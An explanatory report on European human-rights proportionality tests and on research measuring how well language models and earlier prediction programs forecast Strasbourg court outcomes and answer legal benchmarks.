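# How reliably language models apply proportionality and human-rights legal tests

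## What a proportionality test requires and what counts as applying it reliably

Human-rights law lets states restrict most rights if they can justify the restriction. Courts in Europe and many other countries check the justification with the proportionality test, which asks in turn whether the restriction has a basis in law, whether it serves a purpose the law accepts, whether that purpose requires it, and whether it does more harm than the purpose is worth. Researchers have put the same questions to large language models. Because these models are trained to predict text, they can write a fluent judgment on request, but it is harder to tell whether the judgment is good, partly because lawyers themselves disagree about what the test requires.

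### The Convention, its court and an invented case

Much of the research draws on the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that took effect in 1953. It binds the member states of the Council of Europe, which is larger than the European Union and separate from it. The states have what the Council of Europe's *Freedom of Expression* calls the "initial and primary obligation" to protect the Convention's rights. People who have failed in their national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which decides whether the state violated the Convention.

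Article 10 protects freedom of expression. Article 10(2) allows restrictions that are "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of the purposes it lists. These are national security, territorial integrity, public safety, preventing disorder or crime, protecting health or morals, protecting other people's reputation or rights, protecting information received in confidence, and upholding the authority and impartiality of the courts.

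Suppose a march through a city centre ends in violence, and the city bans all demonstrations there for three months, citing public safety. It could instead have limited their route and time, which the police think would have prevented a repeat just as well. Demonstrations fall primarily under Article 11, on freedom of assembly, but its second paragraph has the same structure as that of Article 10, on freedom of expression. The two articles are read together because the European Court of Human Rights held in *Ezelin v. France* (1991) that protecting opinions is one of the objectives of free assembly.

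### The court's questions in order

The court first asks whether there was an interference, meaning a state act that restricts the exercise of the right. The threshold is low. The court's *Guide on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which its registry prepares, counts suspended convictions and purely symbolic damages as interferences, though a bare complaint about a "chilling effect" is not enough. The city's ban clearly qualifies. The right protects only peaceful assemblies, but according to the Council of Europe's *Freedom of assembly and association (Article 11)*, incidental violence does not forfeit that protection unless the assembly had a disruptive purpose. Even if the march were unprotected, the ban would still restrict people who were nowhere near it.

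The next requirement is lawfulness. The restriction must have a basis in law, and people must be able to find that law and foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what it means for them. The law must also contain safeguards against abuse. The court tolerates some vagueness because no statute can settle every case in advance. In 2020, however, it ruled against Hungary over an app that let voters anonymously share photographs of their ballot papers, because no provision prohibited this and the effect of the provisions that the authorities applied instead was too uncertain. In the example, the city acts under a published statute that allows it to close named areas to demonstrations for a limited time, with a right of appeal, so the ban meets the lawfulness requirement.

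The city's restriction also passes the legitimate-aim step, because public safety is on the exhaustive list of permitted aims and the march did turn violent. The court sometimes rejects an aim that a government invokes, or accepts only one of several. (Article 18 separately forbids states to use permitted restrictions for ulterior purposes.) Passing this step shows only that the city's purpose is of a permitted kind. A decision-maker that stopped here would approve almost any restriction for which the authorities had named a permitted aim.

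The court decides most cases on necessity, according to the guide. The state must show a "pressing social need", a standard less strict than "indispensable" but stricter than "useful" or "reasonable". The national authorities must give relevant and sufficient reasons. There must also be no other means of reaching the same end that would interfere less seriously with the right, a requirement that the guide takes from *Glor v. Switzerland* (2009). In *Fáber v. Hungary* (2012), where the police had detained a man for displaying a flag in protest at someone else's event, the court held that the state had to look for the least restrictive means that would let both demonstrations go ahead.

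The case law is more specific about general bans on demonstrations. Such a ban is acceptable only if there is a real danger of disorder that milder measures cannot prevent. The authorities must also consider how the ban affects demonstrations that pose no danger, and whether a smaller area or a shorter period would be enough. The city's ban fails nearly all of these requirements. It is based on one march, it covers silent vigils as well as angry crowds, and milder limits were available.

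### The margin of appreciation and the scholars' version

The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, in judging whether a restriction is necessary. The margin is narrow where press freedom is at stake and wider where European states have reached no common view. Where two Convention rights conflict, such as a newspaper's freedom of expression and a celebrity's privacy, and the national courts have weighed them by the criteria in the court's case law, the court requires strong reasons to substitute its view for theirs. Whether a restriction was justified is therefore a different question from whether the national authorities stayed within their margin, and a person or model that answers the first may disagree with the court without having reasoned badly.

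*Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), about a British ban on political advertising on television and radio, showed how far the margin can displace the rest of the test. The campaign group argued that the central question was whether Parliament could have adopted less restrictive rules. *Case Law Strasbourg Animal Defenders v UK* (O Fathaigh, 2013) reports that the majority replied that the "core issue" was whether the legislature had acted within its margin when it adopted the general measure. The majority gave weight to the quality of the review in Parliament and the national courts, and the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the lack of a European consensus on such advertising widened the margin further. The court found no violation. The city in the example could try the same defence, but a ban that a council announces after a single afternoon of trouble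 has no comparable record of scrutiny.

Legal scholars usually describe a tidier test. In the summary by de Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, the state's measure must

1. pursue a legitimate aim;
2. have a rational connection to that aim (suitability);
3. be necessary, in the sense that no less restrictive but equally effective alternative exists;
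4. survive balancing, so that the importance of the state's interest outweighs the seriousness of the restriction.

This list leaves out lawfulness and makes suitability a separate step. The words "equally effective" matter a good deal, because a total ban on demonstrations will often prevent more violence than any milder rule. If the police in the example had thought so, the ban could have passed the third step on the strict reading, leaving the fourth as the real test.

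The European Court of Human Rights follows a looser structure. It does not always rule explicitly on whether there was a pressing social need. It may find a violation simply because the national courts applied the wrong standards, without considering how severe the sanction was, as it did in a case against Azerbaijan in 2023. De Hert argues that many judgments use no structured test, that scholars dismiss these judgments as poorly reasoned, and that the academic formula is often a proposal for what courts should do, presented as a description of what they do. This reading is polemical, but the court's own guide gives it some support. Marking a language model's answer against the four-part scheme therefore holds it to a standard that the court itself does not always meet.

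The proportionality test does not apply to some rights. Article 3 of the Convention forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and it has no second paragraph listing permitted aims. If the city's police beat a detained marcher to learn who had planned the violence, a court would decide only whether the beating was torture or inhuman or degrading treatment, not whether the information justified it. An answer that assessed aim, necessity and balance here would be wrong even if it reached the right result.

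### Alexy's weight formula

Balancing has attracted the most theory, and the best-known account comes from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. His *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) states the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. To apply it, a judge grades the harm to the right, grades the importance of the competing aim, and compares the two. Alexy defines the importance of the aim as the damage it would suffer if the state did not interfere with the right, so the judge compares an actual harm with a hypothetical one.

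The grades are light, moderate and serious, and Alexy takes them from German constitutional cases. Making tobacco firms print health warnings is a light interference with their freedom to pursue a trade, while banning tobacco outright would be a serious one. In another case, a court had ordered a satirical magazine to pay 12,000 marks to a paraplegic reserve officer it had called a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". The Federal Constitutional Court treated the damages as a serious interference with free expression. It found damages for "born Murderer" disproportionate because the phrase was part of a running joke about surnames and did moderate harm at most. It let the award for "cripple" stand because the word was a serious attack on the officer's personality.

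To show the structure, Alexy gives the grades the numbers 1, 2 and 4 and combines them in a weight formula:

Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The top line belongs to the right and the bottom line to the competing aim. On each line, I is the intensity of the harm on that side. W is the abstract weight of the principle, meaning its rank apart from any particular case; the right to life, for example, outranks the general freedom to do as one likes. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions: 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible, and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the aim prevails if it is below 1. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and the legislature may decide as it likes.

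Suppose the city's ban had passed the necessity test and reached this last step. Closing the centre to every demonstration for three months is a serious interference, which scores 4. The benefit to public safety is moderate, which scores 2. The abstract weights are equal, so both can be 1. The ban certainly restricts assembly, so that premise has a reliability of 1. The prediction that violence would return without the ban is only plausible, so its reliability is 1/2. The formula gives (4 × 1 × 1) / (2 × 1 × 1/2) = 4, which is above 1, so the ban is disproportionate.

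The city would still lose if the gain in safety were also rated serious, because 4 / (4 × 1/2) is 2. With equal abstract weights, a serious interference based on merely plausible evidence can never pass on this scale. Alexy applies the same arithmetic to a German judgment on cannabis. The court upheld the prohibition although it called the legislature's factual assumptions no more than "maintainable", so by this arithmetic it cannot have regarded the interference with liberty as more than moderate. The city would therefore do better to argue that a ban lasting three months in one district is only a moderate interference. If both that argument and the serious gain in safety are accepted, the result drops to 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1, a stalemate, and the ban stands.

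The Strasbourg court does not assign grades or multiply them. Alexy does not expect judges to do arithmetic either. He uses the numbers to illustrate a structure, and the real premises are judgments about degree that someone has to defend with reasons.

### Whether the two sides can be compared at all

Many critics think the comparison makes no sense because the values are incommensurable, meaning they share no common measure. The American judge Antonin Scalia wrote in 1988 that such balancing was like asking "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that, without rational standards, weighing is either arbitrary or unreflective habit.

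Alexy answers that judges compare how much each thing matters from the point of view of the constitution, not the things themselves, and that a shared point of view and a scale, however crude, are enough to make comparison possible. People may disagree about what the constitution values most, but they are then disagreeing about the same question, which presupposes common ground. This seems a fair reply to the claim that nobody can rank a light burden on tobacco firms below a serious danger to health, but it does much less to justify the arithmetic. Petersen, in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* (2013), points out that multiplying and dividing require a ratio scale, on which one value can meaningfully be called twice as great as another, and that Alexy himself concedes that constitutional values have no such scale. The choice of numbers can then decide the case.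 For example, a court might weigh a moderate harm to a right of moderate abstract weight against a serious harm to an aim of light abstract weight, with equal evidence on both sides. With grades of 1, 2 and 4, the two sides tie at 4. With 1, 2 and 3, the right wins by 4 to 3, and with 1, 2 and 5, it loses by 4 to 5.

Even without numbers, careful judges can grade the same facts differently. In *Constitutional Rights, Democracy, and Representation*, Alexy (2014) describes a German case about the screening of young men's personal data, including their religion and native country, to find potential terrorists after September 2001. The majority of the constitutional court and the dissenting Justice Haas both followed the procedure but disagreed about how serious the interference was. The majority argued over eleven pages that it was weighty and held the screening unconstitutional. Haas argued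 over four pages that it was slight and would have upheld the screening.

The necessity step largely avoids this problem. Petersen explains that it compares only how much equally effective measures restrict the same right, so nobody has to weigh safety against freedom of assembly. If a model accepts that less restrictive route limits would work equally well but still approves the city's ban, it has made a mistake regardless of anyone's values. At the balancing step, a model that disagrees with the court may only have graded the competing interests differently.

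### Four meanings of "reliable"

Saying that a language model applies the test reliably can mean that it agrees with the court. This is the easiest sense to measure, because the court publishes its judgments and each ends in a finding of violation or no violation. If the court found a violation in 80 of 100 test cases, a program that always answered "violation" would be right 80% of the time. This figure is called the majority baseline, and only accuracy above it shows any skill. The test cases or their outcomes may also have been in the model's training text, a problem called contamination, in which case the model may be remembering the judgment. A wrong answer may come from not knowing the law or from failing to apply it. Researchers can partly separate these two causes through retrieval, in which software finds relevant legal texts, such as earlier judgments, and adds them to the prompt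 (the model's input).

Reliability can also mean giving the same answer each time. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different outcomes. A model that struck down the city's ban in six runs out of ten would be of little use to the people who wanted to march. But consistency doesn't show that a model has applied the test correctly, because it could uphold the ban every time and still be wrong.

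A third meaning is that legally irrelevant changes to a case do not affect the verdict. The verdict should not depend on the name of the city, on which side's arguments come first, or on whether the council calls its measure a "ban" or a "temporary pause". If it does, that is a framing effect, which human decision-makers also show in proportionality analysis. The difficulty is deciding which changes are irrelevant. If the new version of the case says that the city had already tried fixed routes and that five marches in a row had turned violent anyway, the verdict should be open to change. A model that never changed its verdict would be too insensitive to relevant facts.

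The most demanding meaning of reliability is procedural fidelity, the degree to which the steps of the test produce the decision rather than merely supply its headings. A model without it might approve the ban because public safety sounds important, then write a paragraph under each heading to match. Lawyers can look for this by grading the reasoning at each step. Because that is slow, some researchers use a grader model, a second language model that marks the first one's answers and whose marks need checking against those of lawyers. Alexy distinguishes internal justification, where the conclusion follows from the premises, from external justification, where there are good reasons for the premises themselves. An answer that calls the interference serious, the benefit slight and the ban proportionate lacks internal justification, and a reader can see that without taking any view on demonstrations.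 But a consistent text can still have been written to fit a conclusion chosen beforehand. Detecting that takes an experiment in which the researcher removes the milder alternatives from the facts, leaves everything else unchanged, and sees whether the finding on necessity changes and whether the verdict changes with it.

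## Predicting violations at the European Court of Human Rights

Researchers compared computer predictions with the Strasbourg court's decisions several years before language models could write a passable judgment. Their programs took part of a case as input and predicted either a violation or no violation. Later tests of GPT models reuse some of the same data and scoring methods, so the problems with the early studies still matter.

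### From word counts to neural networks

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic study to predict the court's decisions using only the text of its cases. The dataset had 584 cases, with 250 under Article 3 (torture and inhuman or degrading treatment), 80 under Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 under Article 8 (private and family life). The court had found a violation in half of them, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The best program averaged 79% accuracy, with 75% on Article 3, 84% on Article 6 and 78% on Article 8.

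The program worked by counting. For each article it took the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases and recorded how often each one occurred in a case. It also grouped phrases that tend to turn up in the same cases into 30 "topics". A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, then gave every phrase and topic a weight, choosing the weights that best separated violations from non-violations in the training cases. For a new case it computed

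score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x measures how much of a phrase or topic the case contains, each w is the weight of that phrase or topic, and b is a constant. A positive score meant "violation".

By 2020 Masha Medvedeva's group at the University of Groningen had extended the method to nine articles, with an average accuracy of 75%. The group also found that the 2016 training text still contained arguments by the court that referred to the outcome, which inflated the results (Medvedeva, Üstun et al., *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, 2021).

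Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, moved to neural networks and about 11,500 cases. They trained on judgments up to 2013 and tested on 2,998 from 2014 to 2018. Their best program used BERT, an early language model that could take in only 512 word fragments at once. Because the average test case had about 2,600 words, they had BERT process each numbered fact separately and added a layer that weighted and combined the results. This version scored 82.0, against 71.8 for word counting on the same cases.

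The 2019 scores of 71.8 and 82.0 are macro-F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision (how many of the program's "violation" answers are right) with recall (how many of the actual violations it finds). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two outcomes, so the rarer outcome counts as much as the common one. In the 2019 test set, 66% of cases were violations, so a program that always answered "violation" would have had an accuracy of 66% but a macro-F1 of only 39.7. The 79 from 2016 is an accuracy and can't be compared with the 82.0 from 2019, but the gain from 71.8 to 82.0 is real because both scores are for the same cases. The 2019 programs did much worse at identifying which article the state had violated. On articles with fewer than 50 training cases, the best of them scored about 11 out of 100.

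### Verdicts without a test

No part of the 2016 formula corresponds to a step of the proportionality test. Article 8 shows this best, because it is the only one of the three articles with a general limitation clause like that of Article 10. In Aletras and colleagues' list of the most heavily weighted topics, the second-strongest sign of an Article 8 violation was a group of phrases from the limitation clause itself, such as "interest national security" and "prevention disorder crime". A judge treats these as aims that can justify an interference. In the program, they moved the score towards "violation" whether or not the aim justified the interference, presumably because judgments containing them more often went against the state.

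The police in the city that banned demonstrations for three months might think that limits on route and time would have prevented violence, or that such limits would not have prevented it. The finding on necessity may depend on this difference, but a program of this kind trained on assembly cases would miss it, because the 2016 method deletes common words before counting and the standard list it used includes "not".

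Neural networks are less crude because they take word order into account. They could in principle learn something like the steps of the test, but Chalkidis and colleagues trained theirs only on outcomes and couldn't tell whether the networks had learned this. In a case about a police beating, one network gave high weight to "concussion" and "bruises", which are relevant, but also to "Kharkiv", the city where it happened. When the researchers replaced names and places with generic tags, the score of their best program fell from 82.0 to 80.1. They concluded that their programs offered no justification that a lawyer could trust.

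The 2016 study has also contributed to a debate about whether judges follow the steps the law sets out. The program predicted outcomes with 76% accuracy from the factual background of a case, but with only 62% accuracy from the section containing the legal arguments. Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts and less to legal rules. The evidence is weak, as they partly concede, because 360 of the 584 cases had no separate section of legal argument for the program to use.

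### What 80% accuracy can hide

If 77 of 100 cases end in a violation, a program with 80% accuracy gets only three more right than the majority baseline, which always predicts a violation. The program might identify 75 of the 77 violations but only 5 of the 23 non-violations, wrongly predicting a violation in the other 18. Another program might identify 60 violations and 20 non-violations. Its accuracy is also 80%, but it is far better at distinguishing the two outcomes. Its macro-F1 is therefore higher, at 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the first program and 0.44 for the baseline.

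The majority baseline also changes over time. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, collected Article 6 judgments by the court's seven-judge Chambers. The Chambers had found violations in 87% of the cases before 2015 but in only 70% of those from 2015 on. A program with 80% accuracy would therefore do worse than always predicting a violation on the older cases, but 10 percentage points better on the newer ones. Many researchers balance their training cases so that a program doesn't learn to favour the more common outcome, but the cases it would be used on remain unbalanced.

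### Facts that the court wrote afterwards

All of these programs learned from the "facts" section of published judgments. The court writes that section itself and knows the outcome by the time it publishes. It may leave out details that turned out not to matter and dwell on those that support its conclusion. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged the problem but gave reasons to think it was limited: the court mostly relies on the facts as national courts established them, and the parties seldom dispute its summary. The researchers could not check this because they had no access to the original applications.

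When the court asks a government to respond to an application, it often publishes a "communicated case", which summarises the applicant's account and lists questions for the government. This is typically years before the judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues at Groningen used these documents as a check, training the same kinds of program twice on the same set of cases, once with the facts from the final judgments and once with the communicated cases. They call the first task "classification" and only the second "forecasting". The table gives accuracy in per cent for word counting and for their version of the 2019 neural network.

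| Year of judgment | Always "violation" | Word counting, final facts | Word counting, communicated case | Neural network, final facts | Neural network, communicated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60 | 78 | 68 | 84 | 68 |
| 2019 | 58 | 79 | 67 | 92 | 65 |
| 2020 | 67 | 62 | 65 | 56 | 62 |

For 2019, the neural network's accuracy dropped from 92% to 65%, and its advantage over word counting disappeared. Tests on 2016 and 2017 judgments showed the same pattern. For 2020, every program did worse than the majority baseline on both kinds of text. The researchers looked for a change in the length, vocabulary or countries of the cases, found none, and treated the year as an anomaly.

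Part of the drop comes from missing information rather than hindsight in the court's drafting. A communicated case gives only the applicant's side, and a good lawyer would also predict less well from that alone. But the 92% is itself suspicious. This network used only the first eight facts of each judgment, each cut to 128 word fragments, and the researchers note that the opening facts generally concern the applicant and the procedure. It is hard to see how anyone could assess necessity from those facts.

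Forecasts of cases that are still pending avoid the problem. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, presents a website that posts such forecasts and compares them with the court's eventual decisions. The forecasts were around 70% accurate.

### Selected cases, giveaway phrases and memory

Published judgments are also a small and unusual sample of the complaints that people make. In 2015, according to Aletras and colleagues, single judges rejected some 78,700 applications and three-judge committees about 4,100 more, while the court delivered 891 judgments on the merits. The court's database did not include the rejected applications, so the program had no examples of hopeless complaints to learn from. The cases that reach judgment are also legally atypical, because national courts have already ruled on them and they may be the ones that the rules alone do not settle. Accuracy on this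 sample is therefore weak evidence of how well a program would sort the court's incoming applications, a use that researchers often propose.

A program can also do well by picking up cues that have nothing to do with the merits, a problem known as shortcut learning. In the most direct test, *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) predicted whether each of 33,158 British employment tribunal claims would win, lose or end in some other way. Their word-counting program relied on 5,000 three-word phrases. They had a language model, DeepSeek, pick out those that might give away the result, such as "claimant failed to", and it chose 200. A program that used only those 200 reached a macro-F1 of 56.1, against 62.3 for the full set. Employment-law specialists working from the same short summaries scored about 51.

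Watson and colleagues then removed the 200 phrases and trained the program again. It scored 61.6, almost as much as before. They take this to mean that judgments contain real predictive information apart from the giveaways. That is plausible, but the list was rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, DeepSeek agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", reads like the ordinary name of a type of wage claim, so the 200-phrase program may partly have learned which types of claim tend to win. Other giveaways probably stayed in the text. The experiment shows that a program can score well with very little law, but it doesn't show how much of the 61.6 is legitimate.

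A program can apparently improve its predictions by learning an individual judge's habits, which is a shortcut because it does not apply the same test to everyone. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) examined 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Programs trained on one judge's past rulings reached F1 scores of up to 92.9%, while a general program trained on at least 20 times as many examples reached 82.6%. The French civil code gives judges unusual freedom in these cases, so the effect may be smaller at Strasbourg.

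Large language models add the problem of contamination, meaning that their training text may include the outcomes they are asked to predict. Word-counting programs avoid this problem because they are trained only on the cases that researchers give them. Even if a judgment is missing from a language model's training text, later commentary may reveal how the case ended. Watson and colleagues therefore call for particular caution with these models. The safest remedy is to test them on judgments that the court delivered after the model's training data ends.

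### GPT-4o and the applicant's side of the story

In the master's thesis *Forecasting the European Courts of Human Rights' Decisions*, Fernandes (2025) used OpenAI's GPT models to forecast the court's decisions. The input texts were communicated cases released by the Groningen group, so the court had already screened and summarised the complaints, although Fernandes describes the texts as applicants' petitions.

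Fernandes first tested GPT-4o with a prompt and no training examples. On 50 cases, half of them violations, it was right 56% of the time. It identified all 25 violations but only 3 of the 25 non-violations, perhaps because the texts contained only the applicant's account. With short summaries instead of the full texts, accuracy was 58%.

Fernandes then fine-tuned the model by training it further on 200 summaries with known outcomes. Its accuracy rose to 73% on 518 more recent cases, 12 points above the 61% it would have scored by always predicting a violation. Word counting had beaten the equivalent baseline by 9 points on the 2019 judgments, but with about 1,800 training cases, so GPT-4o's main advantage was that it needed far fewer examples. It still missed nearly a quarter of the violations. All the cases date from 2019 or earlier, before GPT-4o existed, so its original training data may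 have included their outcomes. Its 58% accuracy without fine-tuning suggests that it wasn't recalling many of them.

### From violations to damages

When the court finds a violation, it can award money for suffering and distress under Article 41 of the Convention, but no formula fixes the amount. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether programs can predict these awards, using ECtHR-NPD, a benchmark built from 14,575 judgments. The programs received the facts, the articles violated and some economic data about the country, but not the sum the applicant had claimed or the court's reasoning about compensation. The researchers trained the programs on judgments up to July 2019 and tested them on 2,897 from December 2021 to March 2026.

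CatBoost, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees, performed best. Its average error was €9,881, only 10% less than the error from predicting the same typical award every time. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, had an average error of €25,438 when the researchers simply asked it for a figure. Its best setup, which added a compact list of case features and step-by-step instructions, reduced this to €14,384, still worse than the €11,713 error from predicting zero in every case. A few very large errors inflate these averages. Even without the feature list and instructions, half of GPT-5.4's errors were €4,800 or less.

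The court awarded nothing in about a third of the test cases, but GPT-5.4 almost never predicted a zero award. Some models also multiplied a plausible individual award by the number of applicants. In one case with 195 applicants, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €1.5 million, but the court had awarded €7,500. Pu and colleagues note that the models' legal reasoning often looked plausible in such cases even though the numbers were far off.

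The court decides damages after the proportionality test, and several different awards may be defensible on the same facts, so poor results at predicting damages don't show that a model would misjudge necessity. In a more informative side experiment, Pu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-Plus the applicants' claims and the court's reasoning on compensation. The model's average error fell by half, and it identified cases with no award almost perfectly. A model that can extract an answer from the court's reasoning may be unable to reach it from the facts, and a test can't distinguish these abilities if the reasoning leaks into its inputs.

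### Outcomes that could have gone the other way

So far the court's decision has served as the correct answer, but Steging and Zbiegień question this. A losing party can ask for its case to go to the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that sometimes reverses the Chamber's decision. Most cases never get there, so their outcomes are indeterminate if the aim is to predict what the court's highest authority would decide.

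The two researchers tested how much this matters by training the same kind of language model on Article 6 cases with nine different ways of labelling Chamber judgments. One method accepted each judgment as it stood. Another counted a case as a violation if at least one of the seven judges had voted for a violation, and a third kept only the unanimous cases. For one ordinary Chamber case, the model's average violation score ranged from 0.02 to 0.93, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the method.

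Part of that spread may reflect weak models. For Chamber cases from 2015 onward, the usual labelling gave a correlation of only 0.14 between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The Grand Chamber test set had just 34 cases, and the researchers present the experiment as an illustration. A Chamber judgment that nobody overturns is also binding law, so the label is good enough for an applicant who wants to know whether she will win. The objection is stronger when researchers treat the label as the legally correct answer. A 4–3 finding of a violation and a unanimous one both go into the data as "violation", although three judges who knew the law and the full file disagreed with the first.

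### The right outcome by an unknown route

A yes-or-no label also doesn't show which step of the test the state failed. Suppose the court rules against the city because the statute behind its ban contains no safeguards against abuse. The ban then fails on lawfulness, and the court need not ask whether three months was too long. A model that finds the statute adequate but the ban excessive will also predict a violation, and its prediction will be scored as correct even though it got the deciding step wrong.

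High agreement with the court is therefore weak evidence that a model applies the test, because word counts, drafting habits and memory can all produce it. Low agreement is more informative if the model had the whole file, since a model given both sides' evidence that still did no better than the majority baseline over hundreds of cases could hardly be applying the law as the court does. None of the forecasting studies provided the whole file. Their programs saw only what the applicant alleged and what the court asked. The results are better evidence on whether an early summary can help to sort complaints, and they suggest, with qualifications, that it can. Finding out whether a model went wrong on lawfulness or on necessity requires examining its answer at each step.

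## Benchmark scores on legal and human-rights questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way to score the answers. Benchmarks, unlike court outcomes, can test the parts of a legal argument separately. Researchers have produced many legal benchmarks since 2023, but very few of their questions ask whether a restriction on a right was necessary or proportionate.

### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

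American lawyers often divide legal reasoning into four steps, known as IRAC: identifying the legal issue the facts raise, stating the rule that governs it, applying the rule to the facts, and giving the conclusion. For the city that banned demonstrations for three months, the issue is whether the ban violates freedom of assembly, and the rule is Article 11 of the Convention with its case law. Application includes showing that limits on route and time would have worked just as well. IRAC is therefore coarser than the proportionality test, whose steps would all normally fall under application.

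*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) organises 162 tasks, many of them written by lawyers, by IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion) and tests 20 models. Most tasks are short. In one, the model must decide whether the sale of a bicycle falls under the American commercial code, which covers goods, or under the common law of contracts. Conclusion tasks specify the rule and are scored only on the outcome. Application tasks also require an explanation, which a legally trained person graded once for correctness, meaning that it contained no errors, and once for analysis, meaning that it contained the inferences connecting the facts to the rule. An answer stating that the code governs the bicycle sale is correct, but it contains no analysis unless it adds that bicycles are goods.

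OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 82.9 out of 100 on finding issues, 59.2 on recalling rules and 89.9 on conclusions. On applying rules, it scored 82.2 for correctness and 79.7 for analysis. The older GPT-3.5 scored 78.0 on conclusions but only 44.2 for analysis, so it often reached the right outcome without showing why. In one example, the rule let a federal court hear a case only if the parties came from different states and the claim exceeded $75,000. GPT-3.5 correctly rejected a $34,000 claim between a Nebraskan and a Washingtonian because it was too small, but wrongly added that the parties failed the first requirement because they came from different states.

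### Law exams

Later benchmarks use harder problems. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,537 questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. For the 2,841 open questions, three grader models compared each answer with a professor's solution, and the lowest of their three marks became the score. This limits the advantage a model gets from a generous grader in its own family. GPT-5, from August 2025, came first with 70.2 out of 100, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 56.9.

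To check the graders, three lawyers marked the same 50 answers on a ten-point scale. Their marks differed by about two points on average. For each lawyer, the combined grader's mark was closer than the lawyer's own to the average of the other two on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. This is good evidence for using grader models on exam answers when a reference solution exists. The evidence is weaker for contested questions, because Fan and colleagues found the largest gaps between graders and lawyers where the lawyers disagreed with each other. An answer could also lose marks for taking a defensible view of a balancing question that differs from the one in the professor's solution.

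The newest models in the study answered multiple-choice questions with 16 options. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got 52.5% right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, got 52.4%, while guessing would give about 6%. The number of options greatly affects scores. On a separate set of 385 questions about which of five legal statements were correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with four options but 36% with 32, which covers every possible combination of answers.

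A model choosing among four options can often eliminate the wrong ones without assessing every statement, but with all 32 options it must judge all five statements correctly. If its errors were independent, a score of 36% would mean that it judged each statement correctly about 81% of the time. On the same assumption, a model that made each finding in a four-step test correctly 81% of the time would get all four right in about 43% of cases.

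### The right to water

Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, present a pilot of HumRightsBench, which tests reasoning about international human-rights law. They replaced the conclusion step of IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion) with proposed remedies, partly because human-rights practitioners usually have to recommend what a state should do and because a short scenario rarely contains enough facts to establish a violation with certainty.

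All the scenarios concern the right to water. In one, thousands of poor residents of "Aqualess Heights", a settlement in an invented state, depend on a few public standpipes that are often dry. Private boreholes sell them unsafe water at a price equal to several days' wages. One version adds that women and children walk for hours to contaminated sources and risk cholera. Another adds that the state has a "Water for All" policy but has favoured industrial projects in its budget. For each version, the models answer four types of question:

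1. **Issue:** Two multiple-choice questions ask which obligation the state most clearly violated and which kind of failure is most evident. The obligations are to respect the right, to protect it from others and to fulfil it. The failure can lie in the state's structures, its processes or the outcome.
2. **Rule recall:** A multiple-choice question asks which of several rules best applies.
3. **Rule application:** The model ranks a set of rules, typically five to seven, by relevance and gives a reason for each position.
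4. **Remedies:** The model lists up to ten actions that the state could take.

The researchers designed the budget version to show a structural failure to fulfil the right. In May 2026 they asked four models every question five times, shuffling the multiple-choice options between runs. The table gives the share of answers they scored as correct.

| Model | Obligation | Kind of failure | Rule recall | Ranking rules | Remedies | Overall |
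|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (Flash preview) | 0.540 | 0.710 | 0.765 | 0.240 | 0.630 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5 | 0.520 | 0.675 | 0.715 | 0.225 | 0.550 | 0.537 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.473 | 0.595 | 0.774 | 0.180 | 0.520 | 0.508 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.394 | 0.519 | 0.494 | 0.025 | 0.531 | 0.339 |

Qwen 3.5-9B is a small open model, and the scores for its multiple-choice answers come from four runs. The gap between rule recall, at up to 0.774, and ranking, at no more than 0.240, looks dramatic, but much of it may come from the scoring. The researchers compared each ranking with their own using Kendall's tau:

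τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A ranking counted as correct if τ was at least 0.7. Five rules form ten pairs, so a ranking could have one reversed pair (τ = 0.8) but not two (τ = 0.6). A random ranking would pass about 4% of the time with five rules and less than 2% with seven. The three larger models therefore did far better than chance on a strict task, while Qwen's score of 0.025 is about what chance would give.

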